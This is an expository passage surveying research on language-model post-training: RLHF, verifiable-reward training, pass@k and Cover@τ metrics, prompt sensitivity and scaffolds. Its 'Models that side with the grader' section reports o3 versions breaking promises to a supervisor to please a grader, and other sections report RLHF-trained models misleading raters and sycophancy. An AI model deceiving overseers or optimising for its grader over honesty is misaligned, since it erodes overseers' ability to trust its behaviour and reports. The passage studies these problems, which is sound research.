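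Variety tends to fall for the same mathematical reason that confidence rises. Imagine ten equally likely jokes, one of which has a reward 1 higher than the rest. With β = 1, the model will tell that joke 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, it will tell it 99.96% of the time, though raters only slightly prefer it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that with no penalty, the ideal model gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. The paper cites earlier studies in which training for reward alone made translations, summaries and stories less fluent and less varied.

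The main way to preserve variety is to penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, and the penalty's weight, β, sets how strong the evidence is. A larger β weakens the evidence, which preserves more of the original variety but also more of the bad answers. How much variety is worth keeping depends on the task. A user who wants a sum needs the right answer every time, while a novelist who asks for ten plots needs them to differ.

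### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters can be swayed by flattery, but they can also fail to notice a mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they wrote or generated a correction and used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 answers that endorsed the misconception. Crowd workers then chose between the two without internet access. They mostly preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used for Claude 2 did worse. It scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and nearly always did so when the correction had no explanation.

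Training on ratings can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers to reading and programming questions within a few minutes. After training on ratings, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The time limit probably made the effect larger, but contractors who rate answers often work under time limits too.

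*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a study published in Nature the same year, compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The larger models and those with more post-training got more answers right. But the newer models tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions, which earlier models had often avoided, and people who checked the answers often missed the mistakes. The models still failed on some easy questions, so users couldn't identify a range of tasks where they could safely rely on them.

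All the models in the Nature study are now obsolete. The larger ones also had more pre-training, so the study can't show that ratings caused the change. Its definition of reliability is also open to question. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly may be more useful than one that answers 30% correctly and avoids the rest, if someone can find the mistakes.

### Models that side with the grader

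A model trained for reward could learn to do good work or to figure out what its grader wants. As long as the grader rewards good work, both lead to the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, the two preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developer, and the second should keep it more often if the model follows its grader.

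The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. On 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless style choices, even when users supposedly preferred the opposite. Sensitivity to other authorities changed much less.

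The study used an automatic grader, so its result is not direct evidence about human ratings. It also covers only coding, and developers normally add safety training before releasing a model. But Højmark and colleagues argue that such training may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety graders reward will also get full marks. If so, high ratings would be weaker evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is rating it.

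### When people cannot judge the answer

Suppose a model gives a correct but plain answer 90% of the time and a wrong but polished one 10% of the time, and that 60% of raters prefer the polished one because they can't spot the mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the polished answer's reward is then about 0.4 higher. With β = 0.1, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 58, so the model now gives the wrong answer 86% of the time.

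If 60% of raters had preferred the correct answer instead, the model would give the wrong one only 0.2% of the time. Training on ratings can therefore make a model far more reliable than its individual raters if they are usually right, but it makes their errors more consistent when they are usually wrong. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only measure their 60% preference for the wrong answer more exactly.

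Better raters help if they make the correct answer the majority's choice, which is one reason developers now pay lawyers and physicists to rate answers. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much better judging could help. For the hardest misconceptions, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to flatter the user and kept the one with the highest score. About 75% of the chosen answers endorsed the misconception when Claude 2's reward model scored them, compared with about 25% under an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The model had often produced a correct answer that the reward model didn't rank highest.

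AI can also help raters. A critic model might point out that a program fails when its input is empty, and a rater who would have missed the bug can confirm it in seconds. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people who reviewed code with the help of such a model, CriticGPT, did better than people without it about 60% of the time. But critics also make mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, even though its revised answers were generally less harmful. A rater who can't check a criticism has to decide whether to believe it, and may be persuaded by a wrong criticism just as by a wrong answer.

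Ratings help most when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with code, which a rater can run. For a medical opinion or a ten-year forecast, even an expert may have to wait years to find out whether the answer was right. Until then, ratings can improve how clearly the model explains its reasons and whether it addresses the question, but they can't show whether its conclusion is true.

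## Training on answers a machine can check

Training on checkable answers replaces the human rater with a program that checks whether an answer is right, such as whether a model has correctly multiplied 17 by 24. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right may choose the more persuasive one, but persuasive wording doesn't affect the program's result. The method works only where a program can recognise a good answer, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. It has made models much more reliable in these fields, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives them abilities they lacked.

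### How a verdict becomes training

The training software gives the model a problem, samples a group of answers and runs a checker on each. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs the model's program on test cases. A success usually gets a reward of 1 and a failure 0. As in training on ratings, the software then makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

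A popular version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for the *i*-th answer, and the standard deviation, std(*r*), measures how much the rewards in the group vary. The advantage, *A*ᵢ, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or, if it is negative, away from it.

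Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of tries will get all 16 wrong about 72% of the time.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding a right answer also reinforces any useless or mistaken steps in it. The verdict contains at most one bit of information and no guidance on how to do better. As with ratings, training can reinforce only solutions that appear among the model's own attempts.

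### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested how far a model could get without any example solutions. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base directly on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They used a short template to instruct the model to give its reasoning first and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required layout. They called the trained model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

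On the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the rewards depended only on the final answer and the layout of the response.

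Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and there were 10,400 steps. The checkers therefore marked about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 43 years of full-time work, yet the verdicts on correctness contain at most 670 kilobytes of information. People still had to supply several other things:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| Text for pre-training | Mostly people who wrote it for other reasons |
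| Problems, reference answers and test cases | People |
| Checking rules and prompt template | DeepSeek's researchers |
| Worked solutions | The model |
| Verdicts on the solutions | Programs |

The researchers left out example solutions partly because they thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. They also avoided reward models for reasoning because of the risk of over-optimization in long training runs.

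DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make DeepSeek-R1 a usable assistant, the researchers restored much of what they had left out of R1-Zero's training. They began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered the model's performance. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own answers.

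For questions without checkable answers, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 and another on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. Training on checkable answers was enough to make the model good at competition mathematics, but DeepSeek needed examples and ratings to make it pleasant to use.

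### Marking criteria written by experts

For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a legal memo, an expert can write a list of marking criteria, often called a rubric, and a second model can check each answer against it. Suppose the task is to advise a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. A lawyer might award three points for stating the legal deadline for returning it, two for asking where the tenant lives and one for advising the tenant to keep written evidence, and subtract four for an invented court case. An answer that gives the deadline and the advice about evidence, and invents nothing, earns four points out of six, or a reward of 0.67. The training software can use this reward in the same way as the result of checking an arithmetic answer.

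The lawyer writes the criteria once, and the grading model can apply them to thousands of answers. The criteria also contain more information than a rating. At one bit per character, four 60-character criteria hold about 240 bits in total, while a choice between two answers holds at most one bit. It is also easier to judge whether a memo mentions a deadline than whether it is the better of two memos.

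But a rubric covers only what the lawyer thought of. A model might learn to mention every item while giving advice that no sensible lawyer would give. The grading model can also make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them during long training, as DeepSeek found with its reward models. Rubrics are therefore less dependable than running a program on test cases, though they are more precise than ratings.

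### Can the base model already do it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's higher score doesn't show whether training gave it new abilities, because a rise from 2% to 80% on a problem it sometimes solved before training adds as much to the average as a rise from 0% to 78% on one it never solved.

Researchers try to tell these cases apart by giving the base model many tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then

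$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

For a problem that a model solves in 2% of tries, pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. So a problem can count as one the model can solve even if the model nearly always gets it wrong. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after training on checkable answers. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most came from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. Coding problems and questions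 about images gave similar results, though most of the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of mathematics problems. Omni-MATH is the harder one.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
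| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled single-try scores but hardly changed scores for 256 tries, except that long training lowered them on the harder problems. The base model doesn't always overtake the trained models as the number of tries grows. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, and on MATH500 all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries.

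They also compared which problems the models solved. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about training on example answers.

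Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers outperformed its base model at every number of tries. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason. They fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's answers, using only questions the weaker model could already sometimes solve. Its accuracy rose, but the range of problems it could solve didn't. They concluded that distillation widens that range only when it brings in new knowledge, which a checker can't supply.

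### Why training can lose solutions

A model can become more accurate on average while solving fewer problems. Suppose it solves one problem on 50% of tries and another on 2%. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0%, its average accuracy rises from 26% to 47.5%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Kim and colleagues saw this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among test questions the model had solved in 65 to 128 of 256 tries, 83% moved into a higher band after training. Among those it had solved only one to four times, 61% stayed in the same band and 17% dropped to zero. Their explanation is that the eight answers sampled for a hard question are usually all wrong, so that question has no influence, and easier questions determine how the model changes. Those changes can make the model even less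 likely to answer the hard question correctly.

Another of their experiments suggests that training does more than make the model repeat correct answers it could already give. They fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each training question.

| Model | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6% |
| Base model fine-tuned on its own correct answers | 63.4% |
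| Model trained on checkable answers | 74.8% |
| Base model fine-tuned on the trained model's answers | 74.2% |

The trained model's answers were much better teaching material than the base model's own. Kim and colleagues infer that the base model couldn't have produced answers of this quality. They may be right, but eight correct answers are a small sample. The base model may occasionally write an equally good answer, and repeated rounds of sampling and checking may make such answers common.

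### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tries on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one of these numbers at random would have a one-in-1,000 chance on each try, so its pass@1,024 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%.

The researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes to check whether they were lucky guesses. They looked at 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of tries, and found that it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They also removed AIME problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. The coding results are perhaps the best evidence, since a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

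Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show a case where guessing probably matters more. They used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. Given 8,192 tries, a Qwen2.5 model without the extra training solved every problem at least once. They therefore proposed Cover@τ (τ is the Greek letter tau), the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries:

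$$\text{Cover@}\tau=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{p_i\ge\tau\}$$

*T* is the number of problems and *p*ᵢ is the success rate on problem *i*. The term in the sum is 1 if that rate is at least τ and 0 otherwise.

If model A solves every problem half the time, and model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have an average accuracy of 50%. Model A has a Cover@0.2 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of 0%, while model B scores 50% on both. Someone who can check many answers would prefer A, but someone who must rely on a single answer may prefer B because it is consistent.

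Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

With one try, all values of τ count equally. With 256 tries, about 92% of the weight falls on values below 0.01, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of the Qwen2.5 model on two kinds of algebra problem and tested them on a third, integration. PPO is an older training method than GRPO, and KL-Cov is a newer one designed to preserve variety.

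| Training method | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO ranks first on average accuracy and on Cover@0.2, the share of problems solved in at least 20% of tries, but KL-Cov and PPO are clearly better on Cover@0.8, the share solved in at least 80% of tries. On a second group of tests, the model without extra training scored 15% on Cover@0.2 and 1% on Cover@0.8. Training with KL-Cov raised these scores to 34% and 23%.

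These results show that the benefit of training on checkable answers depends on how often a model must succeed before we say it can solve a problem. The training adds little if one success in 256 tries is enough, but a great deal if the model must succeed in four tries out of five. The results don't refute Yue and colleagues, whose hand checks show that the base models sometimes reasoned their way to the right answer.

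### Newly solved problems

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for newly solved problems by tracking each problem individually. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on 976 others. Before training, the model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the test problems.

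After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 problems that it had solved before.

Chance could explain many of the gains. Failing all 256 tries before training shows only that the model's success rate on a problem was probably below about 1.2%, and after training it solved 43 of the 70 newly solved problems only once in 256 tries. If training had changed nothing, a single success would be equally likely to fall in either set of tries. Five successes would all fall in the second set only 3% of the time, and only three of the 70 problems had five or more successes.

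The losses are much clearer. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 32 problems that it had originally solved at least five times, and it had gained only three by the same standard. Chen and colleagues also attribute some of the improvement from short training to better presentation of the final answer, which can raise a checker's score without any improvement in the mathematics.

Their second experiment is better evidence that training can avoid these losses. They updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. A model learns nothing from such a group under ordinary GRPO, so they used a method that lowers the probability of each wrong answer, leaving more for answers that weren't sampled. On two difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

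They then developed a method that concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. On MinervaMath, it raised accuracy on a single try from 24.4% to 37.1%, while pass@256 stayed at about 81%. A standard method had reduced it to 72.4%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems.

Stopping training earlier also helps. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose by only 0.4 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.6. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, instead predict that longer training can help. A model first concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows its range, but once those solutions are nearly certain, further training can strengthen better ones that were rare. Their analysis mostly treats an answer as a single token, and Chen and colleagues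 saw no late recovery. Both groups favour learning more from wrong answers, which preserves variety.

### Combining known skills

Experiments with invented tasks can give clearer evidence that training creates new skills, because researchers control what a model has seen. In a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, models had learned individual operations such as *f* and *g* but had never seen them combined, as in *f*(*g*(*x*)). *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that training with rewards taught the models to combine the operations, and that they could use what they had learned in new settings.

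The practice problems have to require combining operations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used rewards to train two copies of one model, one on single operations and the other on chains of three. On unfamiliar chains of four, the copy trained on single operations improved from about 5% to 15%, and the copy trained on chains of three improved to 43%.

A model may still need to see the basic methods first. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic in which symbols replaced the usual numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One copy of the model saw solutions that worked forwards through the steps, another saw solutions that worked backwards, and a third saw both.

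All three copies got about 80% of the short problems right. They then trained with rewards on longer problems. The forwards copy levelled off at about 60% and the backwards copy at about 50%, while the copy that had seen both methods learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95%. Neither of the other copies discovered the method it had not seen, even though using it would have earned more reward.

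In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a result between these two. They trained models on human chess games, then on artificial examples of reasoning, and finally on chess puzzles with checkable answers. On easy puzzles, the last stage reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it made correct moves common that had been nearly absent, which is close to creating them.

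### The base model barrier

Mathematical results help explain why rewards sometimes fail to produce anything new. A combination lock with 20 wheels of ten digits has 10²⁰ settings. Trying settings at random is hopeless if the lock gives no response until all 20 digits are right, but 200 tries are enough if each wheel clicks at the right digit.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove similar results for a simplified language model. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of checked answers needed to make it reliable grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. A base model that gets the right answer once in 50 tries is a good starting point. On a problem where the model does no better than random, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, so training may need exponentially many tries, which they call the base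 model barrier.

The barrier applies when the checker judges only the finished answer. If a checker can judge each token as the model writes it, the number of tries needed grows only in proportion to the answer's length. That requires a reliable checker for partial solutions, which is often harder to build than a program that compares final answers.

The proofs cover only the worst case, and only models in which training adjusts just a final, linear layer. Real models can make progress on hard problems by practising easier ones. Suppose a solution has 20 independent steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the solution about once in a million tries. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will complete the solution 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost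 never solved before.

### What the model can already reach

This example shows why it is hard to tell elicitation from creation by looking at the training method. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking instead what a model can produce within a realistic budget of sampling and search. They distinguish four cases: the model already shows the desired behaviour often, shows it so rarely that only repeated sampling finds it, could reach it only through a series of improbable steps, or cannot reach it at all. Strengthening behaviour in the first two cases is elicitation. Creation means bringing behaviour within reach, whether through rewards, examples, tools or new information.

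In November 2026, Qu proposed predicting what training with rewards will do by measuring how often the model already produces a complete solution and how well it performs each component skill when tested on it alone. If both are high, training should make success more frequent. If the model has the skills but never produces a full solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks a skill, it probably needs other training first.

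Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The table shows the accuracy of three small models on mixed sequences of two to four operations, before and after training with rewards.

| What the model had learned beforehand | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
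|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |

Neither Qwen model improved, although both performed the two operations almost perfectly. Gemma improved because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, even though it had solved none of the test problems. After training on a hundred examples of mixed sequences, all three models produced complete solutions often enough to learn from the rewards.

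The first measurement therefore predicts the results well if researchers take it on the training problems. The second is less convincing, because models that had seen the adding operation only inside mixed examples almost never performed it correctly on its own, yet they improved when trained with rewards. Qu acknowledges that measuring component skills hasn't yet been shown to improve the prediction.

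This account explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base model could already solve within a few hundred tries, so training had little new ability to add. The composition experiments began with tasks the model rarely or never solved completely, so training could do more than make existing solutions more frequent. Both kinds of study found that training depends heavily on what the starting model can already do.

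### From small models to the largest

Most of this evidence comes from small, openly available models. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' comparison had 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used models with 7 billion, as did Dragoi and colleagues. The experiments on combining skills and on chess used models with fewer than 2 billion, where they specify a size. None of these studies compared a model as large as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, with its trained version over hundreds of tries.

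The general mechanism should carry over to larger models, because they also learn nothing from a group of identical rewards, but the exact crossover probably won't. A stronger base model solves more of the hard problems at least occasionally, which gives training more successes to reinforce. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with more pre-training improved faster when trained with rewards, and a language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Kim and colleagues suspect that limited capacity makes a model more likely to lose rare solutions. If they are right, larger models may lose fewer.

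AI systems have since solved problems that had been open for decades, with proofs checked by machine, so the strongest systems can go beyond solutions people had already written. But those systems also benefit from better pre-training, tools and a very large number of attempts. To measure how much training on checkable answers contributed, a developer would have to test the base model on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

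## Wording the prompt and picking the best output

People using a finished model can't retrain it, but they can reword the request, or ask several times and keep the best answer. Either method takes little effort and can turn a useless answer into a good one. Both also make a model's ability hard to judge, because people who publish its outputs seldom say how many prompts they tried or how many answers they discarded.

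### How a prompt changes the probabilities

A prompt leaves the model's weights alone. It changes the text that the model continues, and with it the probability of every possible continuation. A simple way to picture this is to treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. If *k* stands for a kind of document, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

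$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k)$$

Suppose arithmetic questions appear only in textbooks, where 90% of the answers are right, and in careless forum posts, where 30% are. If the question alone implies a 20% chance that the document is a textbook, the model answers correctly 42% of the time. The user then adds the heading "Worked solutions", which is 16 times as common in textbooks as in forum posts. The heading contains no information about how to do the arithmetic, but it provides four bits of evidence (log₂ 16) that the document is a textbook. This raises the odds of a textbook from 1:4 to 4:1, and accuracy rises to 78%.

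Sample questions and answers work the same way, and each additional sample adds evidence. This is how Lin and colleagues got a base model to act as an assistant using three samples. Post-training also makes plain instructions work better.

Real models don't contain a list of document types, and they can use new facts or rules from a prompt. But the picture explains some results that would be odd if a prompt were just a request. For example, *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to essays by the pseudonymous writer janus, mentions that GPT-3 sorted a list better when the prompt looked like a demonstration of sorting in the programming language Python. Such demonstrations nearly always show a correctly sorted list.

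The picture also suggests a limit. In the example, no heading can raise accuracy above 90%, because the model has no better kind of document to continue. To raise it further, the user would have to put something useful about arithmetic into the prompt.

### Harmless changes of format

If a model uses layout as evidence about the kind of document, formatting changes that mean nothing to a person can affect its answer. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions and examples the same and varying details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after "Answer". With a Llama 2 model of 13 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points. This was an extreme case, but larger models, more examples and post-training did not remove the sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues recommended that researchers report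 the range of scores across several formats instead of a single score.

Those models are now obsolete, and some of their apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how their answers were scored. In 2025 Andong Hua and colleagues tested newer models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with a dozen prompt templates. Scores varied much less when another model judged the answers than when rigid rules did. Suppose the right option is B and a model replies that the second option is correct. A program that looks for the letter B marks this wrong. A different template might get the model to write the letter, which would raise its score even though it picked the same option.

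Base models can still be very sensitive to layout, as Liu and colleagues found when a conversation template made Qwen2.5-Math-7B fail every problem.

### One model, two set-ups

Much of a model's input now comes from a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, retries and instructions. Scaffolds can make a large difference even for the strongest models. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends partly on how many actions they take.

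With the same weights, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on this test in November 2026 using the standard scaffold and 100% using one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the scaffolds in a September analysis of the previous version. Under the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

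| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning the model was set to do hardly affected its results with the adapted scaffold but affected them greatly with the standard one, where a low setting did worse than no reasoning. Anyone who had seen only the 17.5% result would have badly misjudged what the model could do. The adapted scaffold was also cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the whole test cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

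OpenAI had already run into this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled its score. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

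Neither scaffold contains hints about the games. People contributed engineering work that lets the model use its own earlier reasoning, so the higher score is good evidence of the model's ability. A human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, but ARC Prize's standard scaffold discards most of the model's earlier reasoning. The standard scaffold is meant for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. Its lower score is also more useful to a customer whose own software discards the reasoning.

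ARC Prize also tested the September model in a third scaffold that let it write and run code. The model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

The wording of a request matters even with a good scaffold. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, so it is most useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence. If the model solves the wrong problem for a beginner and the right one for an expert, the expert has contributed a clear statement of the task, which is much less than the solution but necessary to get it.

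### The Clever Hans worry

An expert can also contribute the answer without meaning to. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Questioners who knew the answer tensed up as Hans tapped and relaxed at the right number, and Hans stopped when they relaxed.

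Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised the same worry about language models in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). A user who knows the right answer will keep prompting until it appears and may then credit the model with finding it. Suppose a question has four options and the model only guesses, never repeating a guess. Its first answer is right 25% of the time. If the user asks it to think again whenever it is wrong, its accuracy rises to 50% after one such request, 75% after two and 100% after three. Accuracy rises because the user rejects each wrong answer, though the transcript makes it look as if the model corrected its own mistakes.

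In 2023, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati found something similar in a harder task. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, then gave it criticism and let it try again. Its results improved, but the accuracy of the criticism made little difference. Most of the improvement came from the extra attempts, which sometimes produced a correct colouring that a program then recognised.

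Pfungst's remedy works for language models too. The person who words the prompt shouldn't know the answers and should use the same wording for every question. They should send any follow-up messages whether or not the first answer was right. Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer doesn't reveal which ones are wrong, although Sharma and colleagues found that it can push a model from a right answer to a wrong one. Someone also has to count every attempt. The ARC-AGI-3 results satisfy most of these conditions, since a fixed scaffold plays all the games and no person steps in when the model goes wrong.

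The worry applies more to some prompts than to others. A follow-up written by someone who has just seen a wrong answer can reveal the right one, while the heading "Worked solutions" helps with every arithmetic question and can't reveal any of the answers.

### An interview with a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky

People can also improve a model's apparent performance by choosing among its outputs. The blogger Lsusr did this in *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy so I...*, where Lsusr wrote the questions and GPT-3 answered as Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. When Lsusr asks the simulated Yudkowsky how it could escape from the simulation, it replies, "You have to kill me." It also gives advice on intelligent characters in fiction and calls cognitive biases a temporary scaffolding for better thinking tools.

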